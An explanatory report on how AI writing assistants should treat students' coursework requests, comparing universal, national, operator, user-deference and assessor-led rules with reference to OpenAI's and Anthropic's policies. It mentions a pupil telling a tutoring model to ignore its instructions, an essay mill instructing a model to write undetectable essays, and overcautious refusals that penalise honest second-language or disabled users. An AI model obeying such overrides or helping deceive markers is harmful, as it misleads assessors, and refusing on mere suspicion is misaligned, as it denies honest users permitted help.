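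This reply works, but it changes the view considerably. The student's nationality and location no longer matter, and British rules apply only because the assessor is in Britain. It would be simpler to ask what the assessor allows. The country version is more clearly useful for deciding what companies must do. If Chinese law requires a restriction, ByteDance has to apply it whichever university its user attends.

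### An operator that sells essays

Following the operator's rules has a different problem. Suppose the Singapore company sells finished essays instead of tutoring, and gives the model standing instructions to write at the level of an average second-year student, include a few small mistakes and never mention AI. If the operator's rules decide what counts as honest help, the assistant should follow those instructions.

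Here the reasons for trusting the operator become reasons against following its rules. The company's local knowledge is about what a marker will believe, and it is accountable to customers who want the essay to go unnoticed. The company may decide how its own product works, but it has no authority over what a grade from someone else's university means.

Operators act within limits set by the provider. OpenAI's ban on academic dishonesty, for instance, applies to businesses that build on its models as well as to individual users. That is a good reason for an assistant to refuse to work for a business that sells essays to students. But the provider applies this rule everywhere, so the view that an assistant should follow the operator's rules relies on part of a universal standard to handle its worst case.

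A defender could instead rely on the law, since some countries prohibit essay businesses. This helps only where such a law exists and is enforced, and an online company can move. In China, two homework apps, Tipaipai and Afanti, said in August 2021 that they would stop offering homework search, according to Lee. The ministry still later required approval for such apps, which suggests it did not want to leave the matter to operators.

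Real instructions will often reveal less than the ones in this example. An essay business can call itself an academic support service and ask the assistant for "sample answers", which an honest tutor might also want. The assistant can still give operators the benefit of the doubt on ordinary matters, such as whether to explain a correction or which style of English to use. It has less reason to do so when an instruction makes sense only if someone is trying to hide the help from whoever marks the work.

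### A rule that teachers or students reject

Governments also set rules that teachers and students disagree with. In May 2025 China's education ministry told students not to use AI-generated content as answers in homework and tests, Ding reported. A year later Wu Xinyi, who teaches English at a high school in Shanghai, told Shan that it was acceptable to use AI to polish an essay and make the language sound more advanced. The two positions may be compatible if polishing a student's own sentences doesn't count as generating an answer, but a strict reading of the ministry's rule would forbid some of what Wu accepts.

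There is a case for following the ministry, because a national rule is meant to be the same for everyone. If the assistant made exceptions for teachers who disagreed, pupils with permissive teachers would get more help. That would be unfair for the gaokao, where pupils all compete for the same university places. But Wu's pupils mostly aren't competing through their homework, and a teacher who has seen their drafts knows better than the ministry whether polished examples help them learn. Wu also described comparing AI essays with pupils' own and finding the AI versions often rigid and formulaic, a lesson that requires an AI essay.

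Students' objections need more caution, since students may benefit from the help they want permission to use, but the objections can still be right. The internet users who thought phone bans and signal jammers were enough had a reasonable argument, and it would have been just as reasonable if they had all been candidates. A candidate's disagreement gives the ministry a reason to reconsider the rule before the next exam, but the assistant should still follow it during the current one.

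The country version is harder to defend if a government uses integrity rules for another purpose. Suppose a ministry banned AI help with a minority language, but not with any other language, and called the ban a measure against cheating. An assistant that always followed the country's rules would enforce it. A defender could borrow from Wong and say that a rule deserves respect only if it serves some of the purposes of an integrity rule, such as making marks reliable or helping students learn. That seems right, but somebody then has to judge which rules qualify. In practice it would be the provider, whose judgement the view was supposed to make unnecessary. If the ban is also law, the provider has to decide whether to comply or leave the market.

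### The Manchester student's rewrite

For the student who asked the Singapore company's app to put an essay draft into polished English, following the country's rules gives no clear answer. If the relevant country is China, the ministry's rule about homework and tests seems aimed at schools, and it doesn't settle whether a university student in Britain may have an essay polished. If it is Britain, there is still no single rule to apply, because British universities disagree about proofreading. Singapore's only connection to the case is that the company is based there.

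The operator version does give an answer, because the company can instruct the model, though it does so without asking the lecturer. If the company tells the model to rewrite whatever users paste in, the student gets a fluent essay but may face a malpractice case under the University of Manchester's proofreading rules, while the company loses little. If the company tells it to correct errors, explain them and leave the rewriting to the student, the help will probably be closer to what the university accepts.

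The operator version would work better if the student used the assistant that the University of Manchester supplies. The university could include its proofreading rules in the assistant's instructions, and students would have a helpdesk to contact when the assistant got them wrong. The assistant would still need to learn the assignment's AI category from the student or the lecturer.

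## Leaving the decision to the user

The company in Singapore knows very little about the student's course in Manchester. The student has the assignment brief, or can look it up, so it may make sense to let the student decide. Under this view, called user deference, the assistant writes what the user asks for, the user decides what to do with the text, and the university deals with any misconduct.

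### Adults and their own submissions

Universities already hold students responsible for what they submit, regardless of who or what helped them write it. Because students bear the consequences of their choices, they have a reason to choose carefully, and they also have better information than the assistant. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar point about models in general, which rarely have access to a user's full situation, intentions or plans for the output.

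John Stuart Mill gave the underlying idea its best-known form in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that society may restrict a competent adult to prevent harm to other people, but not for the adult's own good. On this principle, an assistant shouldn't refuse to write an essay merely because the student would learn more by writing it themselves.

A refusal by one assistant among many restricts nobody, since the student can still write the essay or use another tool. This argument is less convincing if nearly everyone writes with help from the same few models. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) expects AI to become something like basic internet infrastructure, and gives this as a reason to impose few rules that users can't change.

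The argument works only if users know what they are choosing. A student who has never heard that a rewrite might count as malpractice hasn't decided to take that risk. An assistant that defers to users should therefore mention the risk and then do as they ask. The argument is also weaker for children. Mill excluded them from his principle, and OpenAI adds safeguards for users under 18.

### Who asks for a finished essay?

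A student might ask for 1,500 words on the causes of the First World War and submit the result. But a teacher might send the same request to get a model answer for pupils to annotate, or to compare AI essays with the pupils' own, as Wu Xinyi does in Shanghai. A lecturer might want to see how well AI does on an assignment before choosing the assignment's AI category. Someone who isn't enrolled anywhere might be curious about the war, and a novelist might need an essay for a character to hand in.

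Outside education, ghostwriting is mostly lawful and ordinary. Peggy Noonan wrote Ronald Reagan's speech after the Challenger space shuttle disaster in 1986. Staff draft executives' letters to shareholders, and publishers hire ghostwriters for celebrities' memoirs. The audience for a president's speech mainly wants to know whether the president stands behind it. Authorship matters much more for a student's essay, because the lecturer wants evidence of what the student can do.

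Ghostwriting outside education can also mislead people. Drug companies have drafted medical articles that academic doctors signed, and readers took the articles for the doctors' independent judgement. Medical journals now generally expect authors to disclose writing help. Whether ghostwriting deceives anyone depends on what readers infer from the name on the text, and an assistant often can't tell who those readers will be.

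Suspicion would also affect some honest users more than others. Second-language writers have ordinary reasons to ask an assistant to turn hesitant English into fluent English. People with dyslexia, and people who dictate because typing hurts, have ordinary reasons to ask it to turn rough notes into finished paragraphs. An assistant looking for cheats might treat either request as a warning sign, while a fluent student who wants to cheat gives fewer such signs. Some disabled students also have their university's permission to use help that their classmates can't, and they shouldn't have to describe a diagnosis to a chatbot to get it.

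Whether the assistant should trust the user depends on how likely the user is to be cheating and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the user intends to cheat, H the harm of helping a cheat, and C the harm of refusing an honest user. If the assistant must either help or refuse, refusing is better only when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/(C + H). If helping a cheat is four times as bad as refusing an honest user, the assistant should refuse once the probability of cheating is above 20%.

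Someone who favours user deference can make the factual claim that p is usually below the threshold. This could be true of essay requests in general but false in the week before a deadline. They can instead argue on ethical grounds that H is the university's responsibility and shouldn't count in the assistant's decision. That argument would apply even if the assistant were certain that the user was cheating.

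### How OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions

OpenAI's Model Spec is the most developed published text near this view. In it, OpenAI describes the assistant as a tool for empowering users and developers (called operators in this report), and aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. The table shows the Spec's five levels of authority, from highest to lowest.

| Level | Who sets the instruction | Who can overrule it | Example that could affect schoolwork |
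|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec | Nobody in the conversation | Refuse to help with illicit behaviour |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in a message to the model | OpenAI | Stay within the applicable law |
| Developer | The business that builds on the model | OpenAI | Give the pupil hints, not answers |
| User | The person who types the request | OpenAI or the developer | Rewrite this draft |
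| Guideline | OpenAI, in the Spec | The developer or user, even by implication | Point out a conflict with the user's long-term goals |

OpenAI also places some of its own defaults at the developer and user levels. A user can change a user-level default only by asking explicitly, whereas context is enough to change a guideline. In OpenAI's example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed it to swear.

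The lecturer has no level in this order. If the student attaches the assignment brief or quotes from it, OpenAI wants the model to treat any instructions in it as information with no authority of their own. This protects against attackers who hide commands in documents and web pages. It also means that "AI Prohibited" in a brief doesn't bind the model the way it would if an operator wrote it. The phrase can still influence the answer, because OpenAI tells the model to consider the likely preferences of third parties when it interprets a request.

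Several other rules in the October 2025 version favour the user:

- The model should assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and should never refuse unless the order of authority requires it. Asked for a business plan for a tobacco company, it should write the plan without first raising ethical questions.
- It must not act as an "enforcer of laws or morality".
- It must not ask what users intend in order to decide whether to refuse. It could ask about an essay's AI category to choose a suitable kind of help, but not to screen out students who give the wrong answer.

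OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which describes an earlier update, presents the section on limits as covering every reason for the model to refuse. In the October 2025 version, that section doesn't list academic dishonesty, although OpenAI's usage policies prohibit it. OpenAI explains that many violations of those policies depend on how people later use the model's text, and that it handles them mainly outside the model's behaviour. For example, it may take action against a user's account. A student can therefore violate the usage policies with an essay that the model was right to write by OpenAI's standards.

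#### Localisation

OpenAI also limits how far a country's customs can change the assistant. In October 2025 it committed that, in consumer products such as ChatGPT, customisation, personalisation and localisation would not override any principle above guideline level unless the law requires it. On a natural reading, local attitudes to plagiarism could affect when ChatGPT adds a warning, but they couldn't by themselves make it refuse to write an essay.

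If a legal requirement leads the model to leave content out, OpenAI wants it to tell the user, in each response, what kind of content is missing and why. The unexplained upload failure that a journalist encountered during the gaokao would not meet that standard. OpenAI encourages other businesses to make the same commitment on localisation but doesn't require it, so the Singapore company could adapt its app to local customs more freely.

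### The October 2026 revision

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The first is the foundation and, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, means understanding what people want instead of following their instructions word for word. She reports that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change.

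In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. He also found no change in what OpenAI calls its red-line principles. The commitment on localisation appeared under that heading in 2025, so it seems to have survived.

Two new defaults, supporting human agency and following relevant social norms, matter for schoolwork. Newsroom America describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. When a student wants an essay, this could justify either writing it, which respects the student's choice, or explaining how to write it, which may do more for the student's ability to act without the assistant.

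OpenAI seems to want the model to raise such a conflict and then leave the choice to the user. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is substituting its own judgement for theirs. The example is an angry email the user might regret sending. The model can help the user reconsider, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made.

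The default on social norms could still lead the model to consider the lecturer's rule, since a ban on AI in an assignment is plausibly a relevant norm. But if users can change that default, a student could tell the model to ignore the norm. Newsroom America's and Constantin's summaries of the revision mention no rule about schoolwork.

Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have "overdetermined answers". Several principles each lead to the same answer, so the example doesn't show which should take priority when they conflict. He thinks such examples fail to teach the model, or the reader, what to do in difficult cases. A teacher openly asking for a model answer would be an example with this flaw, because intent, agency and social norms all favour writing it. A student asking for a rewrite that the lecturer may have banned would be a more useful example, because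 the student's intent may conflict with the lecturer's norm.

### Where OpenAI stops deferring

In the Spec's clearest example about schoolwork, the user doesn't get to decide. OpenAI imagines a maths app whose developer has told the model to guide a 14- or 15-year-old through an algebra problem without giving the answer. The pupil tells the model to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The correct response is to keep giving hints, because the developer outranks the user. The example doesn't depend on academic honesty, and a developer who wanted the model to hand out full solutions would also outrank the pupil.

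OpenAI gives developers this freedom partly because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose customers. That is a reasonable safeguard for a recipe app. In tutoring, it may discourage useful restrictions, since a student who wants a finished essay will leave a stricter app for a more lenient one, and the lecturer, who isn't a customer of either, can't counter that pressure by switching apps.

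The model should also refuse when users reveal an illicit purpose, even if it would give the same help in another context. In OpenAI's example, the model can tell a shop owner which shoplifting methods to look out for, but it should give no tips to someone who wants to get away with stealing. The rule doesn't specify whether cheating on coursework counts as illicit. If it does, the model has a reason to refuse a student who asks for an essay that the lecturer won't recognise as AI-written. If "illicit" covers only what the law forbids, the answer might depend on the country.

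Third parties also get some protection, because by default the model shouldn't mislead the user, the developer or anyone else. But OpenAI puts this default at user level, so an explicit instruction can override it. The default may not even apply when a student submits an AI-written essay, since the student is the one misleading the lecturer. The lecturer therefore has little protection against a student determined to deceive.

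OpenAI also wants the model to behave somewhat like a conscientious employee, who may push back politely but respects the user's final decision. The model should assume that users want to learn and improve in the long run. In one example, a user wants to resign the next day, and the model pauses before drafting the letter because the user had earlier called saving for a home a priority. Similarly, if a student had talked about improving their English, the model could remind them that a full rewrite gives them little practice.

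### Claims that the user can't give up

Mill's principle protects choices that mainly affect the person who makes them. A student can choose to learn less from an essay, but can't agree on an employer's behalf to accept a misleading grade, or give up the claims of classmates who wrote their own essays. If hidden help harms these people, Mill's exception for harm to others applies, so the user's consent doesn't settle the matter.

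Someone who favours deferring to the user can reply that protecting classmates and employers is the assessor's job. The assessor knows the rule, can question the student and can look at earlier drafts. A disciplinary panel can hear the student's explanation, and the student can usually appeal. An assistant that refuses on suspicion does so without any of these safeguards. Assessors can also redesign assignments or move an assessment into a supervised room, which helps even against students who use a different assistant.

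This reply is persuasive as an argument against turning assistants into investigators. A university has procedures for investigating students because accusations can be wrong, and a company's AI is a poor substitute for those procedures. The reply also explains why the assistant shouldn't demand proof that a user is a teacher before writing a model answer.

The university's responsibility for catching cheats doesn't make it acceptable for the assistant to knowingly help them. The assistant can refuse to take part in a deception without having to police students, just as a locksmith has no duty to patrol the street for burglars but should still turn down a customer who says the house belongs to someone else. Nor can the assistant count on the university to catch cheats, since examiners missed nearly all the AI-written answers in Scarfe and colleagues' experiment.

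The argument for deferring to the user therefore depends heavily on what the assistant knows. If a user asks for an essay without saying why, they may have a good reason, and the assessor is better placed to deal with cases where they don't. Most of that uncertainty is gone once the user has explained that the essay is for assessment and that the lecturer forbids AI.

If a rule depends on what users reveal, the assistant may refuse a candid student but write the essay for one who keeps quiet. Students would quickly learn to keep quiet. The alternative is to treat silence as evidence of cheating, but that would also cast suspicion on teachers, novelists and people writing in a second language.

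### What the Manchester student would receive

Under pure user deference, the assistant rewrites the draft for the student from Chengdu. The Spec would probably lead to nearly the same result if the tutoring app ran on an OpenAI model and the Singapore company had given no instructions about rewriting. Nothing in the student's message, including the request for polished English, is evidence of a wish to deceive anyone.

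OpenAI also tells the model to change only what the user asks it to change in a text, so the rewrite should keep the student's argument and alter only the wording. It might be acceptable for an AI Minimal essay by Carrigan's rule of thumb, although the university doesn't let human proofreaders rewrite passages. For an AI Prohibited essay, it could lead to a malpractice case.

Only the student can easily check which category applies, so the assistant should encourage them to do so. It could return the rewrite with a sentence explaining that some courses forbid this kind of help and that the brief should state the rule. It could also offer to mark only the errors instead. Reading this takes a student who has permission a few seconds, and it gives one who didn't know about the categories a chance to avoid a disciplinary panel.

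Suppose the student then replies that the essay is AI Prohibited but that the lecturer will never know. The assistant should not hand over the rewrite, although under pure deference it would, since the student is an adult and now understands the risk. Accepting the risk of punishment does not give the student the right to accept a misleading grade on behalf of the people who will rely on it.

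## The assessor's rules above a common minimum

On the layered view, if a student admits that the lecturer forbids AI, the assistant should follow that rule because the lecturer sets and marks the work. The only exception is a rule that falls below a minimum standard that applies everywhere. In the 1990s, two business ethicists developed a theory with this structure for companies that operate in several countries.

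### Integrative social contracts theory

A manager posted abroad has a problem much like the assistant's when her suppliers expect a gift that her head office would call a bribe. If she applies head office's rules everywhere, she will treat some harmless customs as corruption, but if she always follows local custom, she will sometimes take part in real corruption.

Donaldson and Dunfee (1994), in *Toward a Unified Conception of Business Ethics*, proposed integrative social contracts theory for cases like this. In *Integrative Social Contracts Theory* (1995), they argued that business ethics still lacked a theory detailed enough for questions such as hostile takeovers and plant relocations.

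The theory rests on a thought experiment. Suppose people had to agree on ground rules for economic life without knowing which company, industry or country they would belong to. They would know that general principles can't settle every detail in advance, and they would want to keep some of their own customs. According to the theory, they would agree on four terms:

1. Communities have *moral free space*, in which they can set ethical rules for their own members.
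2. Those rules must rest on consent, and members must be able to speak against a rule or leave the community.
3. A community's rules bind its members only if they are compatible with *hypernorms*, principles so basic that people can use them to judge all other rules.
4. If two legitimate rules conflict, people should choose between them using priority rules that fit the first three terms.

A community can be any group whose members share tasks, values or goals and can set their own norms, such as a university or a single course.

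### Applying the theory to coursework

Moral free space covers most of what British universities disagree about, such as whether a friend may proofread an essay or whether software may rephrase a sentence. A lecturer who lets students solve a problem sheet together is no less honest than one who forbids it; they have set different tasks, and their marks measure slightly different things.

The most plausible hypernorm for coursework is that students shouldn't deceive their marker about who did the work. Hypernorms also limit what assessors can demand. If a lecturer told students to invent interview data, the assistant should ignore the instruction even though it was in the brief. It should also ignore a ban on AI help that covered only one minority language.

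Consent is harder to establish. In the theory, staying in a community one could leave counts as consent. Students normally accept a university's regulations when they enrol, and they can withdraw. But withdrawing is expensive for someone who has moved from Chengdu to Manchester and paid a year's fees. Opting out is harder still for a gaokao candidate, so the exam's rules need a better justification than consent, such as fairness between candidates.

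The consent condition still rules out punishing students under a ban that the lecturer announced after the deadline. It also favours rules that students had some say in. *Participatory, not Punitive* (2026) reports ten AI policy recommendations that students on a design course drew up. One would limit AI to half of the work on any assignment. Whatever the merits of that limit, students would have less reason to complain about it than about one they had no chance to discuss.

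The theory also says that a rule is *authentic*, meaning that it really is the community's rule, only if most members approve of following it, disapprove of breaking it, and follow it in practice. Taken literally, this test gives the wrong result for coursework, because students could make a ban on AI inauthentic, and so abolish it, if most of the class ignored it. This could realistically happen where enforcement is weak. *Participatory, not Punitive* reports that one student received 80% for a submission that AI had generated entirely, in clear violation of the course policy.

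The layered view should depart from the theory here and treat a lecturer's published rule as binding even if many students break it. Students who ignore the rule still want the lecturer's mark and want others to take it seriously. They can't reasonably rely on the lecturer's authority to award the mark while rejecting the lecturer's authority to set the conditions of the task.

The theory has six priority rules for conflicts between legitimate norms. The table applies each one to coursework.

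| Priority rule | Coursework example |
|---|---|
| A community's own rules govern its internal dealings, if outsiders suffer no serious harm | A lecturer can let a class share drafts of an unmarked exercise |
| A community can choose how to settle conflicts, with the same proviso about outsiders | The University of Manchester lets academics choose each assignment's AI category, so the brief outweighs a department's custom |
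| A larger community's rule outweighs a smaller one's | University regulations outweigh a study group's habit of swapping answers |
| A rule that the wider system needs outweighs one that could damage it | A rule that keeps marks informative outweighs a class's tolerance of bought essays |
| If several rules conflict, agreement among most of them counts | If the department, faculty and university all forbid rewriting, one permissive handbook probably contains a mistake |
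| A precise rule outweighs a vague one | "Correct grammar only" outweighs "use AI responsibly" |

These rules have no strict order, and they can conflict. China's education ministry speaks for a larger community than Wu Xinyi, the Shanghai teacher who lets pupils polish their essays with AI, but her permission is more precise than the ministry's ban on AI-generated answers. The theory doesn't make clear which should prevail. The answer is easier at the University of Manchester, because the university has left the decision to the lecturer.

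### Why the assistant should care about the lecturer's rule

So far the theory explains why a student should follow the rules of a course. The assistant isn't a member of the course and hasn't consented to its rules, so it needs a different reason to follow them.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, offer one. They reject the common assumption that an assistant is aligned with a person if it satisfies that person's preferences. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

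1. People's preferences change over time and between contexts, and other people influence them. A student may want a finished essay at midnight and wish in June that they had learned to write one.
2. An assistant therefore often has several sets of preferences to choose from, and the preferences themselves don't determine which it should serve. Some preferences are also morally unacceptable.
3. The assistant needs some other standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the standards that fit its social role, which for a general-purpose system means the ideal of a good assistant.

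On their account, a good assistant admits uncertainty about what the user wants and leaves hard choices to the user. It recognises that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request. It also respects other people's values and might refuse a request to harm them directly.

Private tutors show how this could apply to coursework. A tutor works for the student, and the student or their parents pay, but most people would expect the tutor to leave marked work to the student. A tutor who writes the coursework has done the job badly, even if the student is pleased. A newspaper's copy-editor, by contrast, may rewrite a paragraph without doing anything wrong. Someone who takes on the role of tutor accepts some responsibility towards the person who marks the work, and a company that advertises a tutoring app invites the same expectation.

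The argument is weaker for a general-purpose assistant, which may act as a tutor, an editor and a ghostwriter in the same afternoon. A company could also try to define its product's role as writing essays for students. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think all relevant stakeholders, not the company alone, should negotiate and agree on the standards. Lecturers have a good claim to be among those stakeholders.

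Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a veto over a model that generates copyrighted stories, even if most users might enjoy it, because respecting people includes taking their claims of ownership seriously. This suggests that a lecturer's decision about an assignment shouldn't lose its force just because 300 students would prefer a rewrite. The comparison is imperfect because the law backs copyright but not most lecturers' rules.

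It is easy to forget the assessor, as one of their examples shows. They list maths homework among the narrow tasks where a model can reasonably learn to satisfy people's preferences, for instance by weighing correctness against verbosity. That seems right for practice problems, but if the homework counts towards a grade, the teacher's view of how much help is fair also matters.

### Anthropic's change of wording

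Anthropic's policy on academic work has moved towards the layered view. In its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), effective from 15 September 2023, Anthropic told customers not to "plagiarize or engage in other forms of academic dishonesty". The *Usage Policy* (2024), effective from 6 June 2024, kept almost the same words but moved them from a list of deceptive content to one of fraudulent, abusive and predatory practices. Under the same heading in the current *Usage Policy* (2026), effective from 12 November 2026, Anthropic tells people not to "plagiarize or submit AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution".

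Anthropic therefore changed the clause after June 2024 and no later than 12 November 2026. It revised the policy at least twice in that period. Anthropic's *usage policy update* of August 2025 announced changes that took effect that September. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) introduced the current version and described most of its changes as clarifications of existing rules. The new wording could date from either revision.

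Anthropic's old wording made dishonesty the offence but didn't specify whose idea of honesty applied. OpenAI's policy still has that gap. Under Anthropic's new wording, submitting AI-assisted work can be an offence because someone else hasn't allowed it. Suppose two students with the same intentions write equally good essays, have Claude polish them in the same way and submit them without comment. If one lecturer has permitted this and the other has banned AI, only the second student has clearly broken the rule.

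Anthropic doesn't specify whose permission counts. The most natural reading is that it has to come from whoever receives the work and sets its conditions, which for coursework is the assessor. If students could give it themselves, anyone who chose to submit AI-assisted work would have permission, and if operators could give it, an essay mill could authorise its customers' cheating. The clause no longer contains the word "academic", so it could also cover a manuscript for a journal or a report for a client.

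The "or" in the clause is also ambiguous. It could mean that either attribution or permission is enough, in which case a student who declares using AI in an AI Prohibited essay satisfies the clause. It could also mean that the student needs permission wherever the assessor requires it, and attribution as well if the assessor asks for that. The second reading fits the word "proper" better, since declaring forbidden help doesn't make it acceptable.

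The clause is a rule for Anthropic's customers and doesn't by itself determine when Claude should refuse. It concerns submitting work, so it doesn't stop a teacher from asking for a model answer.

Anthropic's policy also protects students by treating a finding of academic misconduct as a high-risk use of AI. A qualified person with the authority to change the finding must review it, and the student must be told that AI was involved. A common minimum could reasonably include these protections too, because a student wrongly accused of cheating can lose a degree.

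Many lecturers already write their rules in terms of permission and disclosure. *Wording Matters* (2026) identifies nine recurring rules in policies on students' use of generative AI. It gives a count of 2,508 for the rule that students should check with their instructor before using AI, 1,841 for the rule that they should disclose AI use, and 831 for the broader rule that all submitted work must be the student's own.

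### A decision procedure

For requests that may involve marked work, the layered view could work like this:

1. **Apply the minimum.** If the user has made clear that they want help to deceive the assessor, refuse that help, whatever the operator or user says.
2. **Look for the assessor's rule.** It may be in the assignment brief, the operator's instructions or the user's own account.
3. **Follow the rule if it is available,** unless the rule itself violates the minimum.
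4. **Resolve conflicts.** Prefer a rule for this assignment to a general one, unless a higher authority at the university has ruled out that exception.
5. **Ask if the rule is missing** and would change what help is appropriate. If the user doesn't know, choose help that most assessors would accept, and mention the risk.
6. **Follow the operator and then the user** on everything the assessor's rule leaves open.

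The student from Chengdu has asked for a rewrite in polished English and hasn't mentioned a course. Nothing in the message suggests a wish to deceive, so step 1 doesn't apply. The assistant finds no rule at step 2, so it moves to step 5. Before correcting anything, it should ask in Chinese whether the essay will be marked and what the brief allows AI to do, because even grammar corrections would break the rule in an AI Prohibited essay.

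What happens next depends on the student's reply:

- If the essay is AI Permitted and the brief allows rewriting, the assistant rewrites it and reminds the student to declare the help.
- If it is AI Minimal, the assistant corrects errors and polishes the wording lightly, without changing what the student is saying.
- If it is AI Prohibited, the assistant leaves the draft alone.
- If the student doesn't know, the assistant corrects and explains the errors, but warns that some courses forbid even this.
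- If nobody will mark the essay, the assistant rewrites it as requested.

The student's nationality and the provider's location don't affect any of these answers, although the provider still has to obey the law. Under a universal rule, the assistant would give the same help in all five cases.

The procedure would require an exception to the order of authority in OpenAI's Model Spec, as it stood in October 2025. Under that order, a pasted brief has no authority of its own, so an instruction from the Singapore company to rewrite everything would outrank a ban in the brief. The provider would also have to prevent people from using fake briefs to take control of the model. One solution is to let a brief restrict the help that an operator allows, but never expand it.

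### Can people agree on the minimum?

Critics of integrative social contracts theory have long doubted that anyone can identify the hypernorms. Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo have questioned whether hypernorms are defensible at all, using ideas from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. For Habermas, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free and open discussion. On that view, neither two professors nor an AI company can discover universal principles on everyone else's behalf.

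Defenders have responded by trying to build discussion into the theory. Scholz, de los Reyes and Smith (2019) sought to ground hypernorms in discussion. Freeman and Harris (2009), in *Creating Ties That Bind*, argue that the theory needs to examine the process that connects communities' own rules to hypernorms. For an AI assistant, that process might involve lecturers, students and employers from several countries. An AI company that consulted only its own staff would have weak grounds for claiming it had found a universal minimum.

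The theory also offers a more practical test, which is whether many different religions, philosophies, laws and professional codes agree on a rule. A ban on helping someone deceive an examiner does fairly well. China punishes organised cheating in the gaokao, the Council of Europe has a recommendation against education fraud, and universities that disagree about proofreading still forbid students to submit someone else's essay. A worldwide ban on close paraphrase would do much worse. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because institutions copy one another's codes, but it supports a short list of minimum rules over a long one.

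Under the layered view, the minimum is short so that many disputes are left to the assessor. It only needs to cover cases where no plausible assessor would accept the help. People will still disagree about some of what it covers. For example, they may disagree about whether a student who doesn't disclose a minor use of AI has deceived anyone.

### What if the rule is missing or vague?

The assessor may never have written a rule, or may have written one too unclear to apply. The course in *Participatory, not Punitive* allowed students "to use AI lightly" and said it would strictly enforce its requirement to cite AI use with chat logs. After rereading the policy, one student still wondered what light use meant. Others found that their AI tool sometimes changed or generated more than they wanted, putting them in a grey area without their approval.

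If this is typical, the procedure will often end at step 5, where the assistant has to guess what most assessors would accept. That guess resembles a cautious universal standard, so the layered view loses some of its advantage whenever the rule is missing. How often an assistant can find the rule is an empirical question.

The view is still useful in these cases because the assistant knows what to ask and treats its default as provisional, so a student who later produces the brief can get different help. Where students are told to check with the lecturer, a common instruction in *Wording Matters*, a brief that doesn't mention rewriting doesn't permit it. The student has to ask, and the assistant can help draft the email.

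For a rule like "use AI lightly", the assistant can choose a modest interpretation and make its changes easy to see and reverse. It could mark each correction separately instead of returning a clean new version, which would address the complaint about tools that change too much and give the student a record to show the lecturer. The policy would still be unclear, and only the lecturer can clarify it.

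### Does the view collapse into one of the others?

A critic could argue that the layered view isn't a fourth option. If the minimum is detailed, it is a universal standard. If the university supplies the assistant, following the assessor is much the same as following the operator. And if the assistant learns the rule from the student, the student effectively decides which rule applies.

The views overlap but give different answers in some important cases. Under a strict universal rule, the assistant would not help with an AI-Integrated assignment. Under the operator's rules, it would write undetectable coursework if an essay mill ordered it. Under the country's rules, it could not help with a Manchester problem sheet during the gaokao. The layered view avoids all three results, except where the law requires a restriction.

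The comparison with user deference is the hardest. A student who wants a rewrite can claim that the lecturer allows it, and the assistant usually can't check. In that case, both views lead to the same rewrite.

But the assistant can believe a student about what the lecturer allows without letting the student give permission on the lecturer's behalf. In the same way, a pharmacist may rely on a customer's word about their allergies without letting the customer decide which drugs need a prescription. If a student accurately reports a ban and asks for the rewrite anyway, the assistant complies under user deference but not under the layered view.

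## Copying, paraphrase and shared work: how far countries differ

The choice between the four views depends partly on how much assessors' rules vary between and within countries. If the rules were nearly the same everywhere, an assistant that applied one standard would seldom get them wrong. If they differed only between countries, the assistant could do well just by knowing where a student's university is. Researchers have mostly studied this variation by asking students in different countries about cheating.

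They have found large differences. But students in one country might copy more than students in another for several reasons:

- They, or their teachers, may think copying is acceptable.
- They may not know that it breaks a rule.
- They may expect that nobody will catch or punish them.
- They may have more opportunities, for example because exam halls are crowded.

A difference in what people find acceptable is a difference in norms. The other reasons concern knowledge, enforcement and opportunity. An assistant has a reason to give more help in one country than in another only if assessors in the first country allow more. If lecturers forbid copying and their students do it anyway, an assistant that adapted to the students would be helping them break the rules of the people who mark their work.

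### Copying in exams

Magnus, Polterovich and colleagues (2002), in *Tolerance of Cheating*, tried to measure attitudes directly by asking students in Russia, the Netherlands, Israel and the United States what they thought of a situation in which someone else cheated, rather than whether they had cheated themselves. McCabe, Feghali and Abdallah (2008), in *Academic Dishonesty in the Middle East*, explain that the resulting index combined students' attitudes towards people who cheat, people who help others cheat and people who report cheating.

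Attitudes differed significantly between the four countries. Magnus and colleagues suggested three explanations: culture, the education system and a "coordination effect", in which a person loses more by departing from a norm when other people follow it consistently. This effect could lead two groups of students with the same private opinions to develop very different habits. Where most of the class shares answers, a student who refuses to join in may lose marks and friends, and one who reports a classmate may lose more.

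A much wider survey, *A cross-country evaluation of cheating in academia*, asked 7,213 economics and business undergraduates in 21 countries about copying. Fourteen were in Europe, four in the Americas, two in Africa and one in Oceania. On average, 62% of students had copied. Compared with students in southern Europe, those in the Nordic countries, the United States, the British Isles and the two African countries were less likely to have copied, while those in western and especially eastern Europe were more likely. The researchers found the African result surprising.

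Copying was also more common in countries with more corruption in business. Weak enforcement could explain this correlation just as well as public approval of both, since people who expect no punishment may cheat in exams and in business without thinking that either is right. With only 21 countries, a few unusual ones could also account for much of the pattern.

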